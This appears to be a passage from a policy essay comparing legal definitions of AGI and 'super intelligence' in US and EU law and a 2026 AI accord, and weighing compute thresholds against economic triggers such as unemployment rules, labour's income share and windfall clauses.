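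The commission's definition is extremely demanding, because it also requires AGI to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that outdid every scientist and general but wrote mediocre poetry would not qualify, even though the commission would presumably want it. This strictness does little harm in a recommendation, since Congress can fund research without knowing exactly what would count as success. It would matter a great deal if the programme had to stop, or hand over its results, when it reached AGI.

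The EU's definition of a general-purpose model is much easier to meet. The model must competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't have to match a human at any of them. Ordinary chatbots meet this definition. The view that GPT-4 was AGI also relied on breadth, but the EU's definition doesn't imply that a model is intelligent. Developers have extra duties for a smaller group of models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

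The RAISE Act of 2025 identifies the models it covers by computing power and, for most of them, a minimum training cost of $100 million. Their developers must guard against "critical harm", which the act defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as through a biological weapon. So a model that put a million people out of work would not have caused critical harm, even though the lost wages would far exceed $1 billion.

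The accord's commitments don't depend on whether any system is superintelligent, despite the "Super Intelligence" in its title. They apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. It also promises to ensure that its models don't break into computer systems. These would be reasonable promises for a company whose best model was well short of AGI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and the signatories suggest that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

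### A new name for the same thing

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one.

That meaning, set out in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. Spam filters and programs that suggest what to watch next both meet this definition. American agencies are therefore supposed to call a spam filter "super intelligence", although researchers use the term for machines far more capable than any human.

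So far this is a change of vocabulary. Arnold & Porter point out that the order changes no statute and puts no obligations on private companies. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", which only Congress could adopt, and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI.

The choice of definition could greatly reduce what a law covers. Suppose Congress defined super intelligence as AI that beats most people at most tasks, and replaced "AI" with that term in every existing statute. A rule about AI in hiring might no longer cover a simple program that ranks job applicants, even though the program would treat them exactly as before.

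### Why binding rules avoid "AGI"

A company has to know whether a law applies to it before it trains or sells a model. It can estimate the number of training operations in advance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run, but it can't know whether the result will be AGI. By some definitions, it wouldn't know for years afterwards.

If a law depends on a definition of AGI, a regulator who wants to fine a company has to prove that the definition was met. Microsoft and OpenAI had good reason to agree on a workable test of AGI, but they gave up and used dates instead. A court would have at least as much trouble, because each side would bring expert witnesses and the court could not renegotiate the terms as the companies did.

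The most dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI, so a law that applied only to AGI could take effect too late. As Sarma and colleagues note, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already address this problem. These policies call for stronger precautions when a model gains a specific dangerous ability, whether or not the model is generally intelligent.

Sarma and colleagues call thresholds based on computing power crude, though, because two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do. They add that developers may adjust their training to stay under a threshold, and that outsiders can't easily verify how much computing was used.

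Compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and developers halve the computing needed for the same abilities every year. After three years, an equally capable and equally dangerous model would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the RAISE Act's threshold. It would stay above the EU's threshold for only about two more years.

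Lawmakers accept these faults because the threshold only has to determine which companies must do the paperwork and testing. They can describe the harms separately, as New York did in 2025. A definition of AGI would have to both identify the companies and describe the harms, and it's not well suited to either task.

### Triggers based on jobs and income

For income support, retraining and taxes, the case for waiting is much stronger, and the trigger can be economic. Sarma and colleagues want concrete, observable triggers, and mention job losses and changes in productivity. It is hard to choose a measurement that changes when, and only when, the policy is needed.

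In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households in a recession. The payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The figures come out every month, and nobody would have to prove what caused the rise.

Payments triggered by a rapid rise in unemployment would work well if AI put many people out of work suddenly, but they would fail if the change were gradual. Unemployment could rise by 0.4 percentage points a year, from 4 to 8 percent in a decade, without ever triggering the payments. A trigger for slow job loss would need a fixed reference point, such as average unemployment in the five years before the law passed. It would also need to count people who have stopped looking for work, because the unemployment rate leaves them out.

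**Job losses due to AI.** A government might want to help only the people whom AI has displaced. It could require employers to give the reason for every redundancy, but some would blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and others would avoid mentioning AI. Redundancy figures would also leave out graduates whom companies never hired.

Statisticians could instead compare occupations. If employment falls by 8 percent in jobs that AI can largely do and by 2 percent in otherwise similar jobs, they might attribute the difference of 6 points to AI. They would first need a list of the jobs AI can largely do, which amounts to a work-based definition of what AI can do. The comparison also overstates the number of jobs lost to AI if displaced accountants become electricians, because that raises employment in the comparison group.

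Statistical agencies already estimate labour's share of national income, so a law could raise taxes on capital when that share falls below a set level. But the share can fall without leaving workers worse off. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 in wages. If AI raises output to 125 and everyone's pay stays the same, labour's share falls from 60 to 48 percent. Whether the tax should rise in that case depends on whether the policy is meant to compensate workers for losses or to share the gains.

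**AI's share of income** is the hardest measure to calculate, although it sounds like the most direct. If a bank rents an AI from another company, the payment appears in both sets of accounts. If the bank runs its own model, its profits rise, but no invoice shows how much of the rise came from the AI. The tax office would need a rule for dividing the profit among the AI, the bank's brand and its staff, and every company would argue for the division that gave it the lowest tax bill. As with the Charter's definition, the share would fall as AI got cheaper.

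Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if these became extraordinarily large compared with world output. With world output at about $100 trillion, a threshold of 1 percent would be $1 trillion in annual profit. Determining whether a company has crossed the threshold requires only its accounts and an estimate of world output, and the accounts don't have to separate AI profits from other profits.

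A windfall clause has the same weakness as OpenAI's reported $100 billion test: competition could keep profits low however capable the AI was. The benefits would then go to customers, and the clause would never apply, even if millions of people had lost their jobs. The clause is a sensible way to share a monopoly's profits, but it would be a bad trigger for unemployment support.

Governments can remove some of the delay by passing the law and building the payment system first, so that only the start date depends on the statistics. They would also have to start collecting the figures early. If a ministry wants to know in 2035 how many fewer people companies are hiring because of AI, it needs records of whom they hired before.
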